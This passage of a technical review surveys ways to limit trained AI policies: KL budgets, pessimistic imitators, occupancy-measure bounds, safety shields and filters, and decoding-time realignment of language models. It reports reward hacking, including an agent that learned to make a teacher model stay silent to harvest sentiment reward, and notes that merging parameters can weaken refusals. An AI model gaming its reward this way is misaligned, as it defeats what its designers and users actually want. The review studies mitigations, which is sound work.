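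How alarming this is depends on the size of L, which the theorem doesn't specify. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part as small, roughly the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. In an ordinary programming language that would probably take hundreds of bits, so a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the agent's lifetime might still exclude the bad policy. They too conclude that only a fairly tight lifetime limit would work. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the budget. Training strong enough to find the best policy under a KL limit would find one at least as good at collecting reward. A post-hoc edit that reweights a few candidates by a fixed score almost certainly wouldn't, although one that searches through long simulated plans comes closer.

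### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, measured from Mixtral's own predictions of what a teacher would write.

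The reinforcement learning left Mixtral's parameters fixed and trained a small added network, which learned numbers to add to Mixtral's scores for each possible next token. The program then mixed the resulting distribution arithmetically with Mixtral's original one, searching at each token for the edit strength that would use the intended share of the remaining budget. Removing the added network restores Mixtral exactly, so the teacher was a post-hoc edit with a scorer trained under a budget. Cohen and colleagues had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but either it stopped affecting the agent once the agent had found a rewarding strategy, or it was so high that the agent learned nothing.

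With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, so the agent received a reward of 0.5 each time. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty exchanges into the 256 tokens. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the pattern of silence was established, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used most of its budget on attempts to establish the pattern and succeeded part of the time.

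Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and chose unedited Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It also rated Mixtral's teacher as more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of comparisons.

A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." Nobody counted such conversations, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitation and further than that from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict, as the theory says can happen.

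When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance, and the researchers advise developers to track the total.

The experiment used only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because it had learned too little. The reward was also crude, and saying nothing would be simple even if it weren't the best way to earn reward, so the runs don't test the claim that reward-maximising plans are simple in general. They show that a trained scorer can push a frozen model into behaviour its human examples would rarely contain, and can do so with little compute. Planted-error experiments address what happens when the scorer has a known fault.

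### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose starting from a "pessimistic" imitator instead of a Bayesian one. A Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the person it imitates, so it gives an action some probability if even one plausible hypothesis permits it. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

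Suppose three hypotheses about the human drivers are still plausible at the walkway:

| | Cut across | Wait | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Hypothesis C | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The last row sums to 0.90, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. It never cuts across, because the drivers never would under one of the hypotheses still under consideration.

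If the true description of the drivers is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the drivers do. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the drivers, so any policy that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the drivers. If the true description was among the initial hypotheses, the designer can make the set large enough to keep it there forever with any chosen probability below 1.

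The argument depends only on the probabilities, so it would apply to an edit with such an imitator as its anchor. Such an imitator would also make the veto in a geometric mixture stricter, since an action that people might never take would get a probability of exactly zero instead of a hedged 1%. An earlier theorem by Cohen and co-authors shows that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so its requests become rare.

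Nobody has built a version of this method for a system of realistic size. The exact version, like Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that the method limits how far an agent can surpass the people it imitates, and that someone has to be available to answer the agent's questions.

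### Closeness in states instead of actions

The total variation and KL limits above compare what two policies do in the same state. Even a small difference in actions can greatly change which states a robot reaches. In the loading dock example, the edit changes only 1% of the action probabilities in the corridor, but the edited robot spends about half of its discounted time lying below the dock.

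Another bound compares the *occupancy measures* of the two policies. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state taking each action. The return is the average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ, so no separate penalty for drift is needed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss of return is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the two occupancy measures. For the robot, this bound is 100 × 0.5, or 50 points, which equals the true loss, while the bound based on actions was two million.

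Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to limit the damage from a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true goal is a short total commute. The two are correlated among ordinary human drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions of some base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does.

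They prove that a suitable penalty on the divergence between occupancy measures gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. The reasoning behind such a limit is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under the base policy the error averages zero. Under another policy its average can grow, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't exceed √χ². Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average under the base policy of the squared relative change in how often each state and action occurs. Rearranging gives

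true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 2, the true gain is at least 0.19 standard deviations. With r = 0.5 the bound is negative, so the edited or retrained policy may be worse than the original. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the matching penalty strength as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a perfect proxy needs no penalty. The designer can't fully measure the true reward, so someone has to estimate its correlation with the proxy, r, from a sample of cases that people have judged.

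The chi-squared divergence is also stricter than KL about rare events. If an event takes up 0.01% of the base policy's time, a limit of χ² = 1 allows that share to grow to about 1%, while a KL limit of one nat allows about 15%.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of penalty in simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and on a language model. In every case, penalising differences in occupancy led to more true reward than penalising differences in actions. In some environments, they struggled to find a strength for the action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed a real improvement over the base policy.

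Those experiments relied on training against the penalty, with a second network learning to tell the two policies' states apart. The inequality holds for any policy, including an edited one. But a formula that reweights one action at a time can't enforce a limit on occupancy, because the states an edited policy visits depend on all of its choices. An owner has to run the edited policy, preferably in a simulator, and measure which states it visits.

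## Formal guarantees from blocking actions outright

A limit on how much more often harm occurs still permits some harm. If the system must never break a rule, the designer can set the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescale the rest so they sum to one. Suppose the warehouse robot cuts across the walkway with probability 0.90, waits with probability 0.09 and goes round with probability 0.01. If a rule forbids cutting across, these probabilities become 0, 0.9 and 0.1.

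Blocking actions outright is equivalent to using the score formula with a score of minus infinity for forbidden actions and zero for all others. Of all policies that never take a forbidden action, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the trained policy. That divergence is −ln of the total probability the trained policy gave to permitted actions. If that probability is 0.10, the divergence is about 2.3 nats.

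The difficulty is knowing which actions to forbid, because an action can do no harm itself and still make later harm unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, while it still has room to stop.

### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) solves this with a *shield*, a program computed in advance from a rule and a model of the environment. In one example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

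The designer first writes the rule in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) forbids overflow. The formula

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more one-second steps. The method handles only *safety* rules, which a system can break only at some definite moment. "The robot must eventually deliver the parcel" is not such a rule, because no finite delay breaks it.

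The next step is to build an abstract model that covers only what matters to the rule. For the tank, water leaves at 0 to 1 litres per second and enters at 1 to 2 while the valve is open. The model needs no probabilities or information about the reward. It must include every event that can happen, but it may also include events that never do.

The rule and the model define a game between the controller and the environment, with 602 states for the tank. The environment can do anything the model allows, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. An algorithm first discards every losing state. It then repeatedly discards any state in which every available action could lead to a discarded state, until there are no more to discard. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the controller can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

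When the system runs, the shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. In the tank example, it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate with no outflow would fill the tank to 100.

The system starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there, and every state in the region has at least one permitted action, so the rule always holds. This proof does not depend on the policy, which can be a neural network that nobody understands. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimal interference*: for every action the shield blocks, some environment that fits the model could force a violation after that action, whatever the controller did next.

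A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it isn't permitted. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a post-posed shield works on a policy that has finished learning. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield substitutes the highest-ranked permitted one. Otherwise, it substitutes an "arbitrary but fixed" permitted action.

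Replacement can change behaviour more than rescaling does. If the fixed replacement at the walkway is going round, the probability of that action rises from 0.01 to 0.91, whereas rescaling would raise it only to 0.1. The replacement may also be an action the trained policy never takes, so support preservation is no longer guaranteed.

Alshiekh and colleagues ran their experiments with the shield active while the agent learned. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four domains, but unlike a finished policy, they could adapt to the shield.

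### Moving to the nearest permitted action

A robot that sets speeds or forces has infinitely many actions, so a shield can't list the permitted ones. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead move the proposed action μ to the nearest action a that respects a limit:

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

Here c is the current value of some measured quantity, such as a temperature or a position, and C is its limit. The vector g says how much each component of the action will change the quantity over the next step. The solution is

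a* = μ − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g)).

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would overshoot the limit. If there is no overshoot, λ is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the correction runs along g, because any change perpendicular to g would move the action further without reducing the overshoot.

Suppose the warehouse robot is 9.4 metres along a corridor and must not pass the 10-metre mark. Its policy outputs a forward speed of 2 metres per second and a sideways speed of 1, and the robot holds each speed for half a second, so g = (0.5, 0). It would reach 10.4 metres, an overshoot of 0.4. Then λ = 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and the corrected action is (1.2, 1). The robot ends the step exactly at the mark, and its sideways speed doesn't change.

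Dalal and colleagues train a small network on 1,000 episodes of random actions to predict g. When there are several limits, they apply only the largest correction, which is exact if no more than one limit is active at a time. With the correction again applied during learning, they recorded no violations in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks involving a ball or a spaceship.

The formula covers only the next step, and a heavy vehicle can't stop in one step. Dalal and colleagues allow for this by setting the limits slightly inside the real walls. A *control barrier function* handles the problem more systematically, by letting the remaining clearance h shrink no faster than αh per second. With α = 1, a robot may approach a person at up to 2 metres per second from two metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second from half a metre. With α = 0, it may never come any closer. *CBF-RL*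 (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same kind of one-line projection enforces this condition. Engineers call such corrections *safety filters*.

### Where the guarantee ends

The proof for a shield holds only while the model is accurate. If the tank's inlet delivers 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102. The construction also gives no protection after an observation contradicts the model. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only where the model is right, so they count any such observation as a win for the controller and treat every action from then on as safe.

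A model that allows for more possibilities is less likely to be wrong, but it makes the shield block more actions. A designer who allowed for an inflow of 3 litres per second would have to forbid opening the valve above about 90 litres.

The guarantee also does not cover harms that the rule leaves out. For the submarine game *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues wrote two rules about when to surface. The shield enforced both, but neither rule covers the objects that the submarine has to avoid or destroy.

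In some states, no action can keep the system within its limits. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulate a vehicle on a line that must stay within 1 unit of the centre and can brake at a rate of at most 1. From speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. At position 0.8, moving outward at 0.8, it needs 0.32, so it will reach 1.12 even if it brakes fully. In 350 of 4,096 random starts, the vehicle was inside the limits but could not avoid leaving them. There is no nearest permitted action in such a state, so the designer has to specify some other behaviour.

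Zhang and colleagues choose the action with the smallest predicted violation. If a shove leaves their humanoid robot unable to both stay upright and keep its distance from a person, the robot falls away from the person. They define safety as protecting people, so a fall doesn't count as a violation.

Filters for complicated robots usually rely on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe, because nobody can solve the game exactly. The proof no longer applies when the filter uses a learned estimate, so only testing can show how often it fails.

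### A safe robot that never arrives

Suppose the walkway is closed for the day and a shield forbids crossing it. The policy always takes its most probable action, and its training included no closed walkways. It selects crossing, and the shield makes the robot wait. A second later nothing has changed, so the policy selects crossing again. The robot breaks no rule, but it loses a point every second and never delivers the parcel.

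Choosing the replacement by Q-value doesn't help. Suppose crossing takes one second and going round takes three. The Q-values from training are calculated as if the robot can cross next, so waiting appears to add one second to the trip and going round appears to add two. The robot therefore keeps waiting for as long as the walkway is closed.

Always replacing the blocked move with the first move of a detour also fails. After that move, the policy proposes turning back toward the short route it learned. Turning back is safe, so the shield allows it, and the robot moves back and forth between two places. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls oscillations of this kind "chattering" and notes that earlier studies of control systems reported them.

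A policy that samples its actions does get out eventually. With crossing blocked, it starts the detour with probability 0.1 at each step. Suppose the detour takes three moves, and after each of the first two the policy turns back one move with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1. The first move then takes 10 steps on average. The second takes 100, because the robot usually returns to the walkway and has to start again, and the third takes 910. The robot therefore needs 1,020 steps on average for a detour that a retrained policy would finish in three. If it loses one point per second and earns 10 for the parcel, its average return is −1,010 instead of 7.

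Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in small grid worlds. They trained an agent on a clear path and then put obstacles across it, which the agent hit when it had no shield. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented the collision, but the agent stayed in front of the obstacle forever. In a second world, the obstacle was a gate that opened at the third time step, and the same shield gave the best possible result because waiting happened to be the right choice.

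Their remedy leaves the trained Q-values alone but makes a temporary copy for nearby states. Before a risky move, the program simulates what would happen with the shield in place and updates the copy. Looking slightly further ahead was enough to free the agent:

| Method | Steps relative to the shortest safe path, new obstacles | Same, delayed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that stops | never arrives | 1.00 |
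| Look-ahead shield, horizon 0 | never arrives | 1.07 |
| Look-ahead shield, horizon 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Retrained agent | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The look-ahead shield did better than retraining at the gate because it detected the opening and returned to the old route, while the retrained agent kept taking the longer one. The shield needs a good simulation of the environment, and Jin and colleagues expect it to have trouble with obstacles that move freely. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, then after three steps it could be in any of up to 25 cells, more than half of their grid.

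### Filters added to finished robot policies

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest before-and-after comparison. Two simulated four-legged robots race to cross each other's line, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. Wu and colleagues trained policies with four standard methods for safe reinforcement learning, then added a learned safety filter without further training. They also trained a fifth policy with the filter in place from the start. In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

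| Training method | Safe games, symmetric (%) | Wins, symmetric (%) | Safe games, asymmetric (%) | Wins, asymmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at a violation | 84.2 → 87.6 | 56.0 → 51.3 | 69.7 → 69.1 | 68.1 → 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 75.9 → 89.2 | 52.8 → 53.5 | 68.9 → 76.6 | 51.4 → 41.6 |
| Constrained policy updates | 65.3 → 84.3 | 37.6 → 40.5 | 46.9 → 71.4 | 22.3 → 30.6 |
| Adaptive penalty | 69.1 → 91.5 | 37.2 → 44.6 | 67.6 → 75.7 | 63.0 → 49.5 |
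| Filter present in training | 90.0 | 76.5 | 87.9 | 77.5 |

A violation loses the game, but preventing violations did not always raise the win rate. In the symmetric game, the filter cut the adaptive-penalty policy's violation rate from 30.9% to 8.5%, but its win rate rose by only 7.4 percentage points. In the asymmetric game, three of the four policies won less often with the filter, by 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain this much as in the walkway example, saying that the policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because win rates for some methods varied by more than 12 points between training runs. Even with the filter, robots using any of these policies broke a safety rule in at least 8% of games.

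Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller downside when they added a barrier-function filter to a finished walking policy for a simulated humanoid. The robot had to follow velocity commands without entering protected areas.

| Filter | Runs with a violation (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.63 | 2,428 |
| α = 5 | 5.20 | 2,373 |
| α = 1 | 0.29 | 2,362 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.05 | 2,182 |
| α = 0 | 0.05 | 2,094 |

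At α = 1 the filter removed nearly all violations and reduced return by less than 3%. The loss was probably small because the filter changed the velocity command instead of the joint movements, and the policy had learned to follow many different commands. Removing the last 0.24 percentage points of violations reduced return much more, by another 180 points. When the experimenters also pushed the robot at the start of each run, the strictest filter reduced violations from 78% to about 15% and return from 123 to 116.

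### Training with the filter in place

Oh and colleagues prove that a *perfect* filter, one that blocks an action only when the action would take the system out of the largest region where safety can be maintained, need not reduce return. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available to the learner. Every filtered policy is safe, so none can achieve a higher return than the best safe policy. An agent that learns the best policy with the filter in place therefore ends up with the best safe policy. The theorem doesn't apply when the filter is added to a policy that was trained without it.

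The measured benefit of training with the filter varies a lot. Wu and colleagues' fifth policy, trained with the filter, won 76.5% of its symmetric games, while the best policy with a filter added later won 53.5%. For the walking humanoid, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy together with a learned filter and got a return of 2,365 at a violation rate of 0.05%. Adding an equally safe filter after training gave a clearly lower return of 2,182, but adding a slightly less safe one gave almost the same return, 2,362. In a simulated driving task, leaving the filter out of training cut the return from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), working with a small drone, likewise report in *Safety Filtering While Training* that filters applied only after training often reduce performance.

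The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. Yang and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal among obstacles. An agent trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 test environments with the filter on and 38.7% with it off, compared with 51.4% for an agent that never had a filter. The filtered agent had never had to avoid obstacles itself during training. When Yang and colleagues also penalised it during training for proposing unsafe actions, it succeeded 92.7% of the time without the filter.

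## Comparing reweighting with retraining in language models

Robots that trained with a safety filter often did better than robots that got one afterwards. For language models, a later edit should in theory exactly match the effect of changing one training setting, β, which is the strength of the KL penalty. Developers have to pick β before training starts. If it is too high, the model learns little from the reward, and if it is too low, the model may exploit flaws in the reward. Developers usually train several models with different values of β and keep the best, which is expensive.

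Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to train a model once and then imitate models trained with other penalties. They also trained some of those other models, so their work directly tests whether an edit can replace retraining.

### One training run, many penalties

Let ρ be the reference model, usually one that has already learned from examples of good answers, and let s(y) be the reward for a complete answer y. Ideal training with penalty β produces the reweighted distribution from earlier,

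π(y) = ρ(y) e^(s(y)/β) / Z.

Rearranging gives e^(s(y)/β) = Z π(y)/ρ(y), so the ratio of the two models' probabilities reveals the reward, up to a constant. Now suppose the developer would have preferred the penalty β/(1 − w). Ideal training would then have given each answer a weight of

ρ(y) e^((1−w)s(y)/β) = ρ(y) [Z π(y)/ρ(y)]^(1−w).

Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. This leaves π(y)^(1−w) ρ(y)^w, the geometric mixture of the trained model and its reference. Every penalty therefore corresponds to some edit strength w. Setting w = 0.5 doubles the penalty, and w = 1 makes it infinite, which recovers the reference.

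The algebra also works for negative w, which moves the model further from the reference than training did. The penalty is half the original at w = −1 and a tenth of it at w = −9. Liu and colleagues write λ for 1 − w, so w = −1 is λ = 2 in their notation.

The developer doesn't need the original reward for any of this. The argument also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model. It covers DPO because, as *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) derives, a successful DPO run converges to the same ideal distribution.

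Real training may not reach that ideal. By the result of Chijiwa and colleagues, the trained model is still ideal for *some* reward, and the mixture changes the penalty for that reward. But if training stopped early or produced unintended behavior, the implied reward differs from the intended one. There is also no single retrained model to match. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), two DPO training paths that ended at the same β produced measurably different models.

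In practice the mixing happens one token at a time. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score called a *logit*, then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. A geometric mixture of the probabilities is therefore equivalent to a weighted average of the logits, with weight 1 − w on the trained model and w on the reference. If one token's logit is higher than another's by 3 in the trained model and by 1 in the reference, the trained model favours that token by about 20 to 1. Mixing with w = 0.5 reduces the logit gap to 2 and the odds to about 7 to 1, while w = −1 increases the gap to 5 and the odds to about 148 to 1.

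### Why token-by-token mixing is only approximate

The formula is derived for whole answers, but there are far too many possible answers to add up their weights. Liu and colleagues instead apply the formula to each token and rescale each time, which gives a different distribution from the one derived for whole answers.

A two-step example shows the difference. The reference policy picks L or R with equal probability. R ends the answer, but after L the policy picks x or y, again with equal probability. The trained policy picks L with probability 5/9 and then x with probability 0.9.

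| Probability of picking L | Whole-answer mixture | Token-by-token mixture |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 (penalty doubled) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| w = −1 (penalty halved) | 0.72 | 0.61 |

At w = 0.5, the first step gives L a weight of √(0.5 × 5/9) ≈ 0.527 and R a weight of √(0.5 × 4/9) ≈ 0.471. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives L a probability of 0.53. The two policies also assign different probabilities to the tokens after L, where the weights are √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.671 for x and √(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.224 for y, which sum to 0.894. The whole-answer mixture multiplies L's weight by this sum, reducing it to 0.471, the same as R's. The token-by-token version rescales the weights of x and y to sum to 1, so the 0.894 doesn't affect the probability of choosing L.

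At w = −1 the sum after L is 1.64, because training strongly favoured answer x. The whole-answer mixture includes this sum when weighting L against R, while the token-by-token mixture uses only the rise in L's own probability, from 0.50 to 0.56. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the same correction for the related case of raising one model's probabilities to a power, where the right weight for a token depends on the combined weight of everything that could follow it.

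The gap can be much larger in real text. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-2 two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting distributions to find people who are both. Multiplying token by token favoured completions such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either opening. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave more weight to "Carl Sagan". They also scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token ones.

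Chan and colleagues correct the error with sequential Monte Carlo. The program writes many answers in parallel and keeps a weight for each, which records how far the stepwise probabilities have moved from the intended ones. Periodically, it drops partial answers with low weights and copies those with high weights. The result approaches the whole-answer mixture as the number of parallel answers grows, but more answers require more computation. In their tests, a better approximation sometimes led to better answers.

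Outputs from two prompts about different people differ far more than those of a trained model and its reference usually do, so the error from changing β may be much smaller, though how small can't be determined from the algebra alone.

### Mixtures compared with retrained models

Liu and colleagues first tested a reward simple enough to check by hand. They trained T5-small, a small language model, to summarise news articles with a penalty of β = 0.1, giving a reward of 0 for a summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. The mixtures earned similar rewards to models retrained at other penalties and produced similar spreads of lengths. As the penalty fell, both earned more reward but wrote worse summaries, because a model can satisfy this reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right point.

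The main test used Reddit posts, the larger model T5-Large, and a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries. Liu and colleagues used one model trained at β = 0.1 to imitate penalties from 0.2 (w = 0.5) down to 0.01 (w = −9), and retrained a model at each penalty for comparison. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates, even at negative w. The mixtures indicated that the original penalty was too strong, and retraining confirmed this. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DPO, the mixtures indicated that the penalty was too weak.

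The mixtures matched the retrained models less closely on another measure, the share of human-judged pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. They stayed close at the stronger penalties, but the gap widened as w became more negative. A judge that picks the better of two summaries can miss differences between the models' output distributions, so models with similar win rates may still write different summaries.

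For dialogue, Liu and colleagues used Zephyr-7b, an open chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. They tried mixtures from w = 1 to w = −1 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The original model was already near the best score, but the score stayed close to its peak at w = 0.5. Since a stronger penalty should preserve more of the reference model's abilities, they retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2, the penalty that w = 0.5 imitates:

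| Model | MT-Bench | School maths (GSM8K, %) | TruthfulQA (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before DPO | – | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| Original, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

DPO had lowered the model's maths score by about two thirds, and doubling the penalty recovered most of that loss with little decline in conversational performance. Liu and colleagues used the mixture to find this penalty without searching over training runs. But they did not test the mixture itself on maths, and the maths scores in the table are those of trained models. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using an edit to choose a penalty for retraining than for using the edit in place of retraining.

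Variety is another reason to move back toward the reference model. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) notes growing evidence that models trained on human preferences give less varied answers than the models they started from. It combines the two models token by token to recover some of that variety.

### Running two models, or averaging their weights

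The mixture needs logits from both models for every token, so it doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues reduced both by averaging the two models' parameters, or *weights*, and running the single resulting network, but it scored lower on MT-Bench than the logit mixture. No formula makes averaging the weights equivalent to changing β, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Averaging also creates a new set of parameters, which an approval for the old parameter file doesn't cover.

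Combining parameters can have especially unpredictable effects on safety. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that moved blocks of parameters from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Moving more blocks sometimes made the model refuse harmful requests less often.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, avoid the doubled computation by training one model to imitate the mixture. This is still retraining, but the edit supplies the target. Their reference was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and their trained model was a version of it after 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. After 200 steps of imitating the mixture at w = −0.5, the new model solved 41% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 37.5% for the reinforcement-learned model and 30% for the reference.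 A model that imitated the mixture at w = −9 scored only 29.6%, but its answers were less than half as long as the reference's.

### Pushing past the trained model

Zhu and colleagues also tested the unmodified logit mixture at w = −1 on newer models than Liu and colleagues had used. They compared it with the ordinary DPO model on two chat benchmarks:

| Model | Arena-Hard win rate, DPO → w = −1 (%) | MT-Bench first turn, DPO → w = −1 |
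|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.6 → 9.9 | 7.49 → 7.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 → 19.8 | 6.98 → 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5 → 58.0 | 8.21 → 8.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2 → 36.3 | 7.66 → 7.74 |

The two larger models improved on both benchmarks, and the smaller ones mostly got worse. On a third benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the edit also helped the larger models and hurt the smaller ones. However, the published scores for the two small models are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Zhu and colleagues did not retrain at half the penalty, so their results show that the edit can help, but not whether it matches retraining.

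A negative w amplifies everything that training changed, including side effects. In another version of the method, Zhu and colleagues trained one added layer on preference data containing only single-turn conversations, then mixed the logits computed with and without that layer. On Qwen 7B, moving from w = 0 to w = −1 raised the first-turn score slightly, from 8.21 to 8.51, but lowered the second-turn score from 6.70 to 5.58.

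Stronger reweighting makes the text incoherent, which may be partly because it amplifies small accidental changes from training. Suppose sensible next tokens have about the same probability in both models, but training happened to raise a nonsense token from one in a million to one in 10,000, a change too small to notice. At w = −1, the formula multiplies the nonsense token's trained probability by another factor of 100, so it appears about 1% of the time. At w = −4, the factor is 100 million, and the model produces almost nothing else. In retraining with a weak penalty, the reward can correct such accidents, whereas reweighting only extrapolates from them.

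Liu and colleagues saw this when PaLM 2 had to turn lists of arguments for and against something into prose without adding claims. Close to the reference (w = 0.989), the model invented a point about low-income borrowers in a text on student debt. At w = −1, it kept to the arguments it was given. At w = −4, it copied them word for word and inserted stray numbers and bits of code. They published these outputs as examples and did not compare them with retrained models.

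Two newer studies used extrapolation to skip part of a reinforcement-learning run on problems with checkable answers, with differing results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that both the weights and the token log-probabilities change almost linearly during such training. Extrapolating the outputs beat continued training by 4.2% on average across maths and coding tests. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, extrapolated from the first 15–20% of training on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On a maths benchmark, extrapolating logits recovered only 54–72% of the gain from the full run, while extrapolating weights recovered 87–95%.

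Much of the disagreement may come from which training runs the studies used for comparison. Wei and colleagues used runs that had improved until they levelled off. The first study reports that its gains came partly from avoiding a collapse late in training, and an extrapolation can outperform a collapsing run without predicting it well. Editing weights worked in the second study, which qualifies the earlier finding that averaging weights is worse than mixing logits. Whether weights or logits work better probably depends on the kind of training and on whether the edit moves back toward the reference or past the trained model.

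### The same edit in image generators

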